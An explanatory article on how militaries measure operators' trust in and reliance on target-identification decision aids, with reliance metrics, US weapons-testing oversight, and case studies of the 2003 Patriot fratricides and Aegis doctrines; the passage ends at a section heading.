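# How militaries test operators' trust in decision aids before fielding

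## Trust, reliance and the stages of military testing

Armed forces use software to help people find, identify and attack targets. An air-defense computer sorts the moving objects that a radar follows, called tracks, into friendly and hostile. An image-recognition program marks vehicles in drone video, and a planning tool ranks targets by priority. Such a system is a decision aid if it identifies, ranks or recommends and leaves part of the decision to a person. Commanders expect that person, the operator, to follow the aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The ability to do this case by case is called discrimination.

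Operators who trust a decision aid too much or too little can do harm. They can follow a wrong identification and attack civilians or their own side (fratricide), or overrule a correct one and let a missile through. Testing trust before fielding means finding out how often typical operators will make each mistake, and in what conditions, while the design and the training can still change.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

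Trust is a person's belief that they can depend on a system in an uncertain or risky situation. Reliance is the act of following the system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004) treats the two as separate steps in a sequence. A person's beliefs about a machine shape their attitude toward it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behavior if circumstances allow. Lee and See insist on defining trust as an attitude rather than a belief, but a tester can treat the two as one because both are in the operator's head and are usually measured by asking.

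Factors other than trust also affect whether operators use an aid. Some operators trust the automation and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on. For others, switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust.

Trustworthiness is a property of the machine. Lee and See equate it with capability, meaning how well the system does its job. Engineers can raise it without any operator noticing. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) found that US defense research focused more on trustworthiness, adding features such as explanations and audit trails to "build trust into the system", while few programs studied trust directly. The paper counters this idea of built-in trust by quoting a 2017 report by the Center for Naval Analyses,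 which states that trust "is not an innate trait of the system."

Trust calibration is how closely an operator's trust and reliance match what the system can do in the conditions at hand. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. An operator's trust can also be about right on average but wrong for each task. Suppose an aid identifies ballistic missiles almost perfectly and slow aircraft badly. An operator who trusts it moderately for everything will trust it too little on missiles and too much on slow aircraft. Lee and See call this low functional specificity. They use the term low temporal specificity when trust doesn't change with the aid's capability from moment to moment, for instance when an enemy starts jamming the radar.

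Trustworthiness, reliance and trust each need their own measurement. Engineers can measure an aid's trustworthiness without an operator by comparing its output with the correct answers. Logs of what operators did show their reliance on the aid. To measure trust, researchers use questionnaires and sometimes, as Konaev and colleagues report, recordings of brain activity or analysis of facial expressions.

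Using questionnaire scores in place of measured behavior can be badly misleading. In a 1993 experiment that Lee and See cite, people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation caught 53.4% of its failures in one condition, against 18.7% for the comparison group. Screening out the high scorers would have removed the better monitors. Raees and Papangelis, who reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice, similarly concluded that trust and confidence ratings in general do not necessarily show whether people rely on the advice when they should.

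### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) supplied much of the vocabulary for failures of reliance. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Abuse is a failure of designers and managers, who automate a job without due regard for how the people left in it will perform. Lee and See give civilian examples of misuse and disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a malfunctioning navigation system off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators at some paper mills rejected the automatic controllers, which undercut the purpose of installing them.

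Disuse often starts with false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the event to be detected is rare. Suppose one track in 1,000 is hostile, and an alarm detects every hostile track but also goes off for 1% of the harmless ones. It will sound about eleven times per 1,000 tracks, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore it is responding sensibly to experience, but will miss the real alarm. Parasuraman and Riley blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the event is.

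Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system too readily, even against contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes two forms. An air-defense operator makes an error of omission by overlooking an incoming missile because the screen shows no warning, and an error of commission by firing at a friendly aircraft because the screen labels it hostile. A test has to include both missed warnings and wrong labels, since a scenario with only wrong labels reveals little about how operators behave when the aid gives no warning.

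Over-reliance and automation bias are easy to confuse in test results. An operator may follow a wrong call without any bias because nothing else on the screen or the radio contradicted it. A biased operator has contrary evidence available but gives it too little weight. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, a US Army Research Laboratory report on air defense, cite psychological research in which reliance on automated decisions made operators less attentive to contradictory sources. A log that records only "accepted" or "rejected" does not show whether the operator was biased, so testers also need a record of what other information the operator had. The distinction affects the remedy, because a crew with no contrary evidence needs better sensors or displays, and more training in skepticism will not help it much.

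### From advice to action unless vetoed

Reliance takes different forms depending on how much the machine does by itself. The engineer Thomas Sheridan devised a ten-level scale, which Hawley and colleagues adapted. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At levels 2 to 4 it advises by offering a full set of options, narrowing them to a few, or suggesting one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the operator approves. At level 6 it gives the operator a limited time to veto and then acts. From level 7 upward it acts without waiting, and the levels differ in how much it reports to the operator afterward. At level 10 it leaves the operator out altogether.

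The step from level 5 to level 6 matters most to testers because it reverses the effect of doing nothing. A distracted or undecided operator holds fire by default at level 5 but in effect approves an attack at level 6. Engagements that nobody vetoed will therefore include cases of both considered agreement and inattention, and testers need further evidence, such as eye tracking or questions during the run, to tell them apart.

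Some weapons, such as the US Army's Patriot air-defense missile system, can switch between levels of automation. When a Patriot operator switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode for a ballistic-missile attack, the computer takes control and the crew supervises. Hawley and colleagues regard supervising as a different job from operating. They warn that supervisors lose track of the situation and that their skills decay. They also cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch a display for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. A trial made up of busy twenty-minute scenarios will not reveal that problem.

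How a decision aid produces its output also matters. In older systems, engineers wrote the rules by hand: if a track has this speed and this heading and does not answer an identification query, label it hostile. A learned policy is a rule for acting or advising that comes from training on data or simulated trials. *Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) reports that earlier research on requirements for military systems mostly assumed deterministic algorithms, which perform the same way on every use, whereas machine-learned algorithms can struggle with data only slightly different from their training data.

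Readability distinguishes hand-written rules from learned policies better than consistency does, since a trained network whose parameters no longer change can also return the same answer to the same input. An engineer can often read a hand-written rule, work out where the system will fail, and warn the operators. With a learned policy, the engineer mostly has to try cases to find the limits of the performance envelope, the range of conditions in which the system works as intended. Operators cannot match their trust to the envelope until someone has found those limits.

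### Two crews and 200 radar tracks

Suppose an aid labels 200 radar tracks as friendly or hostile and gets 180 right. Two crews work through the same tracks, following or overruling each label. Because there are only two labels, overruling a wrong one gives the right answer.

| | Right calls followed (of 180) | Wrong calls followed (of 20) | Share of all calls followed | Final mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
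| Crew A | 171 | 16 | 93.5% | 25 |
| Crew B | 162 | 4 | 83% | 22 |
| Following every call | 180 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

A tester who only compares each crew's reliance with the aid's accuracy will prefer crew A. It followed 93.5% of the aid's calls, which is closer to the aid's 90% accuracy than crew B's 83%. Yet crew A made more mistakes and accepted four times as many wrong identifications. It overruled 9 right calls and followed 16 wrong ones, while crew B overruled 18 right calls and followed 4 wrong ones. The reliance rate doesn't show which calls a crew followed. A crew with perfect judgment would follow exactly 90% of the calls and make no mistakes, but a crew that overruled a random 10% of the calls would also follow 90% and would make 36 mistakes on average.

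Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to take such results apart. They separate the loss from relying too often or too rarely from what they call discrimination loss, which comes from relying on the wrong occasions. A simplified version works here. Crew A followed 187 calls; with perfect choices it would have followed all 180 right ones and 7 wrong ones. So 7 of its 25 mistakes come from the amount of reliance and 18 from poor discrimination. Crew B followed 166 calls and with perfect choices would have overruled only 14 right ones, which puts 14 of its mistakes down to the amount and 8 to discrimination. Crew B mainly needs to follow the aid more often. Crew A needs some better means of spotting a bad call. (Guo and colleagues use a fairer yardstick than perfection, namely the best that a rational person could do with the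 information available.)

*Beyond AI advice*, a 2026 paper, reaches a related split through signal detection theory, a statistical method that separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general readiness to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) treats the accuracy of the final decision as the product of both. In the standard formulas, H is the share of right calls that a crew follows, F is the share of wrong calls that it follows, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve:

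- discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- response bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

A crew that follows right and wrong calls equally often has a d′ of zero. A negative c means the crew tends to accept the aid's calls. Crew A follows 95% of right calls and 80% of wrong ones (H = 0.95, F = 0.80), which gives d′ = 0.80 and c = −1.24. Crew B follows 90% of right calls and 20% of wrong ones (H = 0.90, F = 0.20), which gives d′ = 2.12 and c = −0.22. Crew B is far better at telling right calls from wrong ones, and crew A's high H mostly reflects its tendency to accept calls of either kind.

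Willingness to accept an aid's advice is not a fault in itself. Under the model in *Beyond AI advice*, it is better to accept more of the advice if the aid is more accurate than the people using it. The bottom row of the table shows that someone who followed every call would make 20 mistakes, fewer than either crew. Whether the human check is worth having then depends on which mistakes it removes. Treating a friendly aircraft as hostile and treating an enemy missile as friendly have very different consequences, so a real test would need two versions of this table, one for tracks that the aid labels hostile and one for those it labels friendly.

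The table also omits what the crews would have decided without the aid. Guo and colleagues count reliance only where the person and the machine disagree, because agreeing with a label one had already chosen is no evidence of reliance. To find disagreements, experimenters ask for a judgment, show the machine's advice, and then let the person change their answer. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this procedure. It suits an office task better than an air battle, where an operator with only seconds to decide may never form a separate judgment. Twenty of the 22 experiments recruited lay people or online crowd workers, so their methods can be applied to military testing more safely than their numerical results.

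Measuring discrimination requires many wrong calls, but a good aid makes few of them. Crew B accepted the aid's wrong calls on 4 of 20 tracks, which is compatible with a true acceptance rate anywhere from about 8% to 42% (95% confidence interval). An aid that was right 99% of the time would make two wrong calls in 200. Testers can get around the shortage by error injection, which means deliberately giving operators wrong outputs to see whether they notice.

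### Who tests a weapon, and when

*Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the stages of testing for American weapons. Contractors and government engineers carry out developmental testing during design to find faults and inform the designers. Before full-rate production or deployment, government testers carry out operational testing with typical users in realistic conditions to judge whether the system is effective and fit for service. Live-fire testing assesses how well a weapon destroys its target and survives attack.

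Each military service has its own test organizations, such as the Army Test and Evaluation Command. Above them, a Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), approves the operational test plans of major programs and assesses whether the testing was adequate. *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) sets the policy and procedures for this work. A separate research and engineering office oversees developmental testing.

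Developmental testing can establish how trustworthy an aid is and include trials of its displays with a few users. Operational testing gives a much better view of reliance, because ordinary crews do the work under roughly ordinary pressure, but it comes late. The services have traditionally run initial operational tests on equipment from the first, low-rate production runs, so the displays may already be in production when testers find that crews cannot tell the aid's good calls from its bad ones. Involving testers and users earlier would help, but GAO found that Pentagon policies largely failed to require this for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending.

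Oversight has since become thinner. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E to cut civilian staff and drop any function that was redundant or not required by law. A second memorandum, in November 2025, called for less test oversight across the department. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that DOT&E reduced the number of programs on its oversight list in 2025. GAO also asked whether explicit requirements are needed to keep some oversight of programs outside the major category, including classified ones. A decision aid fielded through one of those programs could escape DOT&E's scrutiny.

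Testing after fielding is the least settled stage. The National Academies' committee judged the sequence of developmental and then operational tests reasonable for deterministic systems but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI, largely because developers keep changing the software. Even a small change can alter how the aid behaves, so operators who had learned when to doubt the old version may misjudge the new one. The committee wanted tests with users before each update, especially if it changes what operators see or how the system behaves, and further tests in service whenever the software or the environment changes significantly. In 2022 it found that the Department of Defense had no system for periodically checking whether a fielded AI system still suited its conditions, or for telling operators how well it suited the problem at hand.

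## Patriot: friendly aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly jets, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed the three people aboard. Between the two shootdowns, a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. The shootdowns made up 18% of the eleven engagements by American Patriot units in the campaign.

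Much of the public account of how crews, software and earlier testing contributed to the shootdowns comes from John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist whose team studied them for the Army in 2004. His *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reviewed the Army's human-factors work on the system. MANPRINT is the Army's program for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it develops equipment. His *Patriot Wars* (2017), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, added a personal history going back to the late 1970s.

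### How Patriot labels and engages a track

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to six launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit at radar screens. A battalion control center combines the tracks from several batteries and passes orders down to them. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes a board of inquiry's findings, Patriot's computer identifies hostile missiles by a track's flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an identification friend or foe (IFF) query. The crew then sees a symbol, such as one for a ballistic missile or for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's signal. Failure to answer the query counts towards classifying a track as hostile, although a friendly jet with a broken transponder cannot answer either.

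In semi-automatic mode, the battery holds fire until an operator authorizes the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, though the crew can still abort a missile in flight. The two modes correspond roughly to levels 5 and 6 on Sheridan's scale. Hawley objects to automatic mode mainly because it is nearly all-or-nothing, with few chances for a crew to influence an engagement once it is under way.

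One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the logic for automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where a mostly automatic system was reasonable. Patriot works at lower altitudes, in cluttered airspace where mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use automatic mode.

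In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched from the semi-automatic procedure to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds, because engaging a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for the semi-automatic procedure. The Army left the war confident in both the system and the mode, though scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had hit. Hawley also mentions anecdotal reports that wrong classifications caused near-fratricides in that war.

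### The Tornado

The Tornado was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait in the early hours of March 23, local time. Ground crew had checked its encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before the engines started, and the navigator checked the switches at the right points in the flight. Neither airman knew that the IFF was not responding. The British board thought the most likely cause was a power-supply failure, and some such failures gave no warning in the cockpit.

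A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado began its descent, its flight profile met the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the screen showed one coming straight at the battery. The Tornado did not reply to an IFF query. According to the board, the crew had about one minute to decide. They fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet.

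The crew had little to check the label against:

- All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted IFF code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes. (If a power failure had silenced the Tornado's whole set, this query would have failed too. The board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.)
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay at a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture, which the board thought would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft.
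- They could have waited. The Tornado's path was changing, and the computer would probably have reclassified it. But the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

The Tornado shootdown is a poor example of automation bias in the strict sense, because the Patriot crew had almost no information that contradicted the system's label.

Two details needed to rebuild the event as a test remain unclear. Hawley's 2007 review puts the time available at less than 10 seconds, not a minute, though the figures may cover different intervals, since neither source defines a start and an end. In a minute, a crew could query the track again or radio a neighbor, but in ten seconds it could do little more than accept or refuse. It is also unclear whether the crew or the system fired. The British summary says the crew launched the missile, which suggests a deliberate decision.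 Hawley traces both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the crew would have failed to veto the launch.

### The F-16

On March 24, about 30 miles south of Najaf, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. According to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, the crew had left the battery running automatically while they took cover, so nobody was at the screens to question the radar when it identified the jet as an enemy. The pilot, who took the battery for an enemy missile site, fired an anti-radiation missile at it. US Central Command said the missile damaged the radar and hurt no one, Fox News reported.

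By then, pilots had become wary of Patriot. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth on aircrews who found a Patriot radar locked on to them. Some released chaff, maneuvered hard and called airborne control planes to get the battery to break its lock.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted an additional check before any launch. Units therefore left the system in automatic mode but put its launchers on standby, so it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

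Just after midnight on April 2, Navy Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from a mission over south-central Iraq. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004) gives the most detailed account of what the Patriot crews saw. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter, had been embedded with the battalion but had left by that night, and relied on unnamed sources for the event. They told him that the battery's screens showed a ballistic missile launched from Iraq and predicted to hit the battery's own position. Several batteries appeared to be tracking it, and it did not resemble the false tracks the crews had learned to recognize. Before the war, intelligence officers had briefed the battalion to expect chemical attacks in that area.

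The battalion's control center showed the same missile. Its tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the system fired once a launcher was ready. In Hawley's account, the director only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in that mode.

A tab on the crew's display, track amplification data, would have shown whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors launched before anyone could look at it. Standby had restored something like a requirement for human consent, but a routine readiness order was now enough to satisfy it. A log of that night would show a human command just before the launch, which an evaluator could easily mistake for approval.

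Minutes later, a second battery about 100 miles to the south saw the other F/A-18 in White's flight change on its screen from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. According to Riggs's sources, the officers had an order to launch but also had more time, so they examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the first battery's screen showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once. The battery had lost contact with the battalion and had authority to shoot, but its commanders no longer trusted the display and did nothing. The sources believed these tracks were also friendly aircraft.

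Comparing the two batteries suggests that time made much of the difference, though the comparison is not controlled. Reliance can also change abruptly. A crew that had accepted one false missile as real ignored fifteen a day later, and would presumably have been slow to accept a real one.

### What the investigators blamed

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command concluded that the failure of the Tornado's transponder led Patriot to misidentify the jet, and that the Patriot crew was not negligent. The British board agreed that the crew had followed its rules, but it also found fault with much of the system around them. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, although Iraq's known weapons would have justified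 much narrower criteria. Training had focused on generic threats rather than on Iraqi ones or on spotting false alarms. The board also criticized the rules of engagement, the battery's isolation and the planning of air routes.

The board rejected early press reports that the crew had failed to switch on the IFF or had strayed from the cleared return route. It concluded that the navigator had not switched off the equipment and that the aircraft had followed the published speed and height procedures.

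Accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown conflict more seriously. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that Central Command found operators at two batteries and a command center had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Soldiers also violated standard launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the published summary did not explain the misidentification. Hawley wrote in 2007 that Patriot had misclassified the F/A-18, but in 2017 he said that radar interference had created a track where there was no missile. In that account, the interceptor searched for the missile with its own seeker and detected White's aircraft instead.

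If the computer mislabeled a real aircraft, a careful crew should have been able to spot the error from the speed on the data tab. If interference created a false track, the tab might have shown a missile's speed, and agreement among several Patriot radars would have been weak evidence that the track was real if the same interference affected them all. Which of these happened may remain unresolved, because Riggs reported that none of the battalion's electronic data recorders was working.

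The Army's board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight bias. He thought the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success. Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and eight of those engagements were confirmed successes and the ninth a probable one. The Board identified three shortfalls related to the fratricides. Mode 4 IFF performed very poorly, air-defense systems shared too little information, and Patriot's way of operating suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained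 operators to trust the software. The Board wanted more human involvement and control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

Hawley's team was looking for causes further back. It worked at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defense center and described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Vane was troubled by crews' poor vigilance, their weak grasp of what the displays were showing and, in the wording of Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011), an "unwarranted trust in automation". (Hawley's 2007 review, and two other reports by the team, have Vane saying "absolute trust".)

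The team called the first link in the chain "undisciplined automation", which Parasuraman and Riley call abuse. Patriot's designers had never worked out which tasks were left to the operators or whether people could do them. The second link was misuse by the crews, specifically automation bias. The organization's failures came between the two. It put inexperienced people in key positions, trained by repetition and did not admit the system's weaknesses. The Army's own board had criticized "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Drills reward a crew for completing a sequence quickly, so a crew could pass every one without having to decide that the computer was wrong.

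A spokesman for Raytheon, the manufacturer, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed, and declined to say more. This is at least partly true for the Tornado, because the jet's descent met the programmed criteria. It is also consistent with the British board's complaint that those criteria were wrong for Iraq. The defense is harder to apply to the F/A-18 if Hawley is right about radar interference, because a radar that reports nonexistent missiles is not performing as designed.

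The claim that crews trusted Patriot blindly is also too strong. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war and watched crews in Kuwait struggle to tell them from real ones. Two of the false tracks led to shootdowns, so crews or their superiors must have let most of the others pass. The documents support a narrower claim, that crews tended to follow the system's label when it was convincing, time was short and they had no quick way to check it.

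### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

Iraq was an extreme case of the false-alarm problem that comes with rare events. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties in 30 days against nine engaged ballistic missiles, which it rounded to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. (The exact quotient is nearer 4,600.)

Suppose that one sortie in 1,000 produced a track that looked like a missile. This rate is illustrative, not a measured one. The 41,000 sorties would then produce 41 false missiles alongside the 9 real ones, so a missile symbol would be wrong 41 times out of 50. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

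| Assumed share of sorties that look like a missile | False missile tracks | Real missiles | Chance that a missile symbol is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 4 | 9 | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 18% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 2% |

In the middle row, a crew that fired at every missile symbol would attack 41 friendly aircraft, and one that caught 90% of the false symbols would still attack four. To attack only two, the number actually shot down, a crew would have to catch 95% while still firing promptly at the nine real missiles.

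A crew may still have reason to fire when the symbol is unlikely to be real, since even an 18% chance of a chemical warhead landing on its own position is serious. But the calculation shows that a test needs a realistic proportion of enemy missiles. If half the tracks in a scenario are enemy missiles, a crew that trusts the system will score well, but the score will do little to predict how that crew would perform in a war like this one.

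The inputs are rough. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reported six more Iraqi missiles that Patriot units did not fire at because of where they were predicted to land. Adding them changes the middle row to 41 false tracks and 15 real ones. The ratio could also shift the other way, because about 60 Patriot batteries were deployed and several could observe the same flight. The Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, enough for even a very rare error to lead to a shootdown.

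Base rates also differed by type of target. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that no Iraqi aircraft flew during the war. Philip Coyle, a former head of the Pentagon's operational test office, told the paper that almost any aircraft overhead had to be American or British. A crew that knew a track was an aircraft could have been nearly certain it was friendly, whatever the IFF showed.

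### What earlier tests had shown

According to Hawley's 2007 review, operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot's automated engagement logic misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem. Information about it did not reach operator training or the procedures that units used in battle, and users continued to believe that Patriot would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

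The Defense Science Board wrote that many training exercises had also exposed the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF, and it was puzzled that nobody had produced a robust fix. An Army lessons-learned briefing described by Government Executive reported that too few aircraft had been positively identified in past tests and exercises in the region. It also warned that twelve years of concentrating on ballistic missiles had weakened some crew skills, including those needed to track everything else in the air.

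The Army had assumed that operators would make up for the computer's classification errors, but Hawley found that no test had checked this. Testers had evidence that the computer made mistakes but had not measured how many of them crews would catch. This is probably the most important gap in Patriot's test history, because the case for fielding an imperfect classifier depended on the people supervising it.

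Part of the reason was that human-factors evaluators kept to much the same methods as the operator's job changed from running the system to supervising it. They had begun in the 1980s by examining controls, displays and symbols and by asking users for their opinions. Opinions are weak evidence here, since operators new to a function often do not know what they are missing. When tests did show signs of poor crew performance, officials tended to dismiss them as isolated training issues to fix later, and mostly never fixed them. Hawley also criticizes the human-factors community because it never discussed in its assessments whether crews could effectively supervise the automation.

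There was also no clear standard to test against. American air-defense systems had to operate under "positive human control". Hawley says nobody had clearly defined this requirement, and that officials treated it as met by "a warm body at the system's control station". After the war, *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) proposed that control is positive only if the decision whether to shoot results from conscious problem solving rather than uncritical acceptance of the system's recommendation.

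There were also warnings outside the tests. In 1992 Hawley wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automated air defense and argued unsuccessfully against routine use of automatic mode. He and colleagues published a version of the paper in 2005. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later said that the 1992 paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. Hawley claims only that human-factors researchers can predict the kinds of error a design will produce, not when or how often they will occur.

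The last warnings came in the weeks before the invasion. Riggs was in a battalion operations center in Kuwait when a Raytheon employee burst in and shouted at soldiers not to fire on what looked like an incoming missile. Soldiers said afterward that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. An internal Army report found that a battery in Jordan had already seen false missile tracks, but nobody had told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait. Raytheon's on-site trainer could not reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practice against them.

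Some of these claims are hard to check from outside because Hawley was both a critic of the program before the war and its leading analyst afterward, and because the full investigations remain classified. The Defense Science Board and the Army's briefing independently support the claims about IFF and, more generally, the claim that known problems were left uncorrected.

### Software, training and certification afterward

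The first remedy came after the F/A-18's loss, when the Air Force, which controlled air defense in the theater, barred Patriot units from firing without specific authorization, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this took Patriot out of the fight, since a ballistic missile could arrive before permission was given. No more missiles came, and similar restrictions were still in force in 2017. The British inquiry led to recommendations that every aircraft's IFF be checked after takeoff and that a cockpit warning cover every kind of IFF failure.

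The Army then changed the software. A function called Weapon Safe replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. It requires operators to explicitly approve each engagement, so an order to make launchers ready can no longer fire a missile by accident. A larger package of fixes, Post-Deployment Build 6, came with a new fire coordination center in the battalion command post. The center was meant to give more people a better picture of the air battle than two soldiers in a van could have.

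The Army tested the package in 2006 with soldiers as the crews, and Hawley's team evaluated human performance. Simulated fratricides, and the lost tracks and broken network links that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test could not clearly show whether the new design was at fault, because the crews had completed their training without reaching the required standard of performance. Test planners also rewrote parts of the scenarios to work around what the crews could not do. Rewriting scenarios this way removes the surprises that would show whether crews can recognize a wrong label.

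Hawley describes "enormous pressure" to approve the software anyway and fix the problems later. The formal request to release it mostly left out the human-performance findings. Army procedures made this easier. A program manager whose equipment fails a test has to submit a plan to correct the failure, and an independent evaluator tracks progress. But if the fault was in training, the evaluator believed it had no authority to demand a plan from the commands responsible. Army test procedures also classed soldier performance under "supportability" rather than system performance.

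Crew certification changed less than the software did. Before 2003, units certified crews largely on whether they could carry out set procedures, and certification had become the aim of training. Hawley and Mares (2007), in *Developing Effective Adaptive Missile Crews*, described one battalion's program for certifying crews in twelve steps, from basic through advanced skills, followed by training to maintain those skills. They proposed improvements and urged commanders to train crews on ambiguous cases in which the computer might be wrong. They argued that replaying the errors of 2003 would not be enough, because the next war would bring different ones. The Defense Science Board had likewise asked for complex scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

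The Army Research Laboratory and the air-defense school tried such training with soldiers from an operational unit, using expert instructors and repeated practice with feedback, and got good results. Units got access to the simulators, but Hawley reported in 2011 that the Army had done little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered more important. By then the Pentagon's test director had concluded from a further Patriot test that operating the system required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. The Army's evaluators had reached the same conclusion about the 2006 software.

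Three years later the school was still looking for a better way to decide what its crews needed to learn. In *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014) observed that Patriot training still broke the job into separate tasks. They recommended adding analyses of how experts decide and how crews work together, and the school agreed to try this on air-battle training.

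Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Army had come to accept that Patriot can be wrong. Instructors covered incidents like those of 2003 and taught operators to query the system about its classifications. But courses were not much longer than before, and the Army still moved people out of air-battle jobs before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 continued to occur in operational tests of new software, particularly when events did not go as expected and crews faced situations they had not trained for.

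## Aegis: Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Gettysburg

Aegis, the US Navy's counterpart to Patriot, is a combat system that links a warship's radar, computers and missiles. Like Patriot, it can label tracks, pick out targets and fire without waiting for a person. The Navy trained its crews to make the decisions themselves, while the Army trained Patriot crews to trust the system. Aegis crews still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and an American fighter in 2024. In 1988 the crew made the wrong decision even though the system had the right data. In 2024 the equipment that should have marked the fighter as friendly was failing, and the sailors on duty did not know.

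### Doctrines, the rules a crew switches on

An Aegis crew automates part of its work by activating doctrines, which are preset rules that make the system take a certain action when a track meets certain conditions. Kahn and colleagues compared the doctrines with Patriot's modes and found close equivalents.

| Aegis | Patriot | What the system does | What is left to the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Manual identification | Shows the track's position, speed, IFF reply and electronic emissions | Choose a label |
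| IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode | Labels the track | Check the label |
| Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode | Picks out threatening targets | Decide whether to fire |
| Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode | Fires at targets that meet set conditions | Halt the engagement |

Patriot has a single mode for automatic identification, while Aegis divides the task among three doctrines that a crew can use separately or together. The IFF doctrine queries aircraft within a chosen area. The identification doctrine labels a track friend, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply. The drop-track doctrine removes tracks that look like weather or other clutter. A badly set drop-track doctrine would cause errors of omission that no operator could catch, because the removed tracks would no longer appear on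 the screen.

This flexibility makes testing harder. Three doctrines that can each be on or off give eight combinations, and the settings for areas, thresholds and automatic firing add more. A crew that catches most wrong labels under one combination may do worse under another. The doctrines also depend on data from other equipment. If a friendly aircraft's IFF reply does not arrive, the identification doctrine can mislabel the aircraft even though it follows its rule exactly.

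### How the Army and the Navy used similar machines

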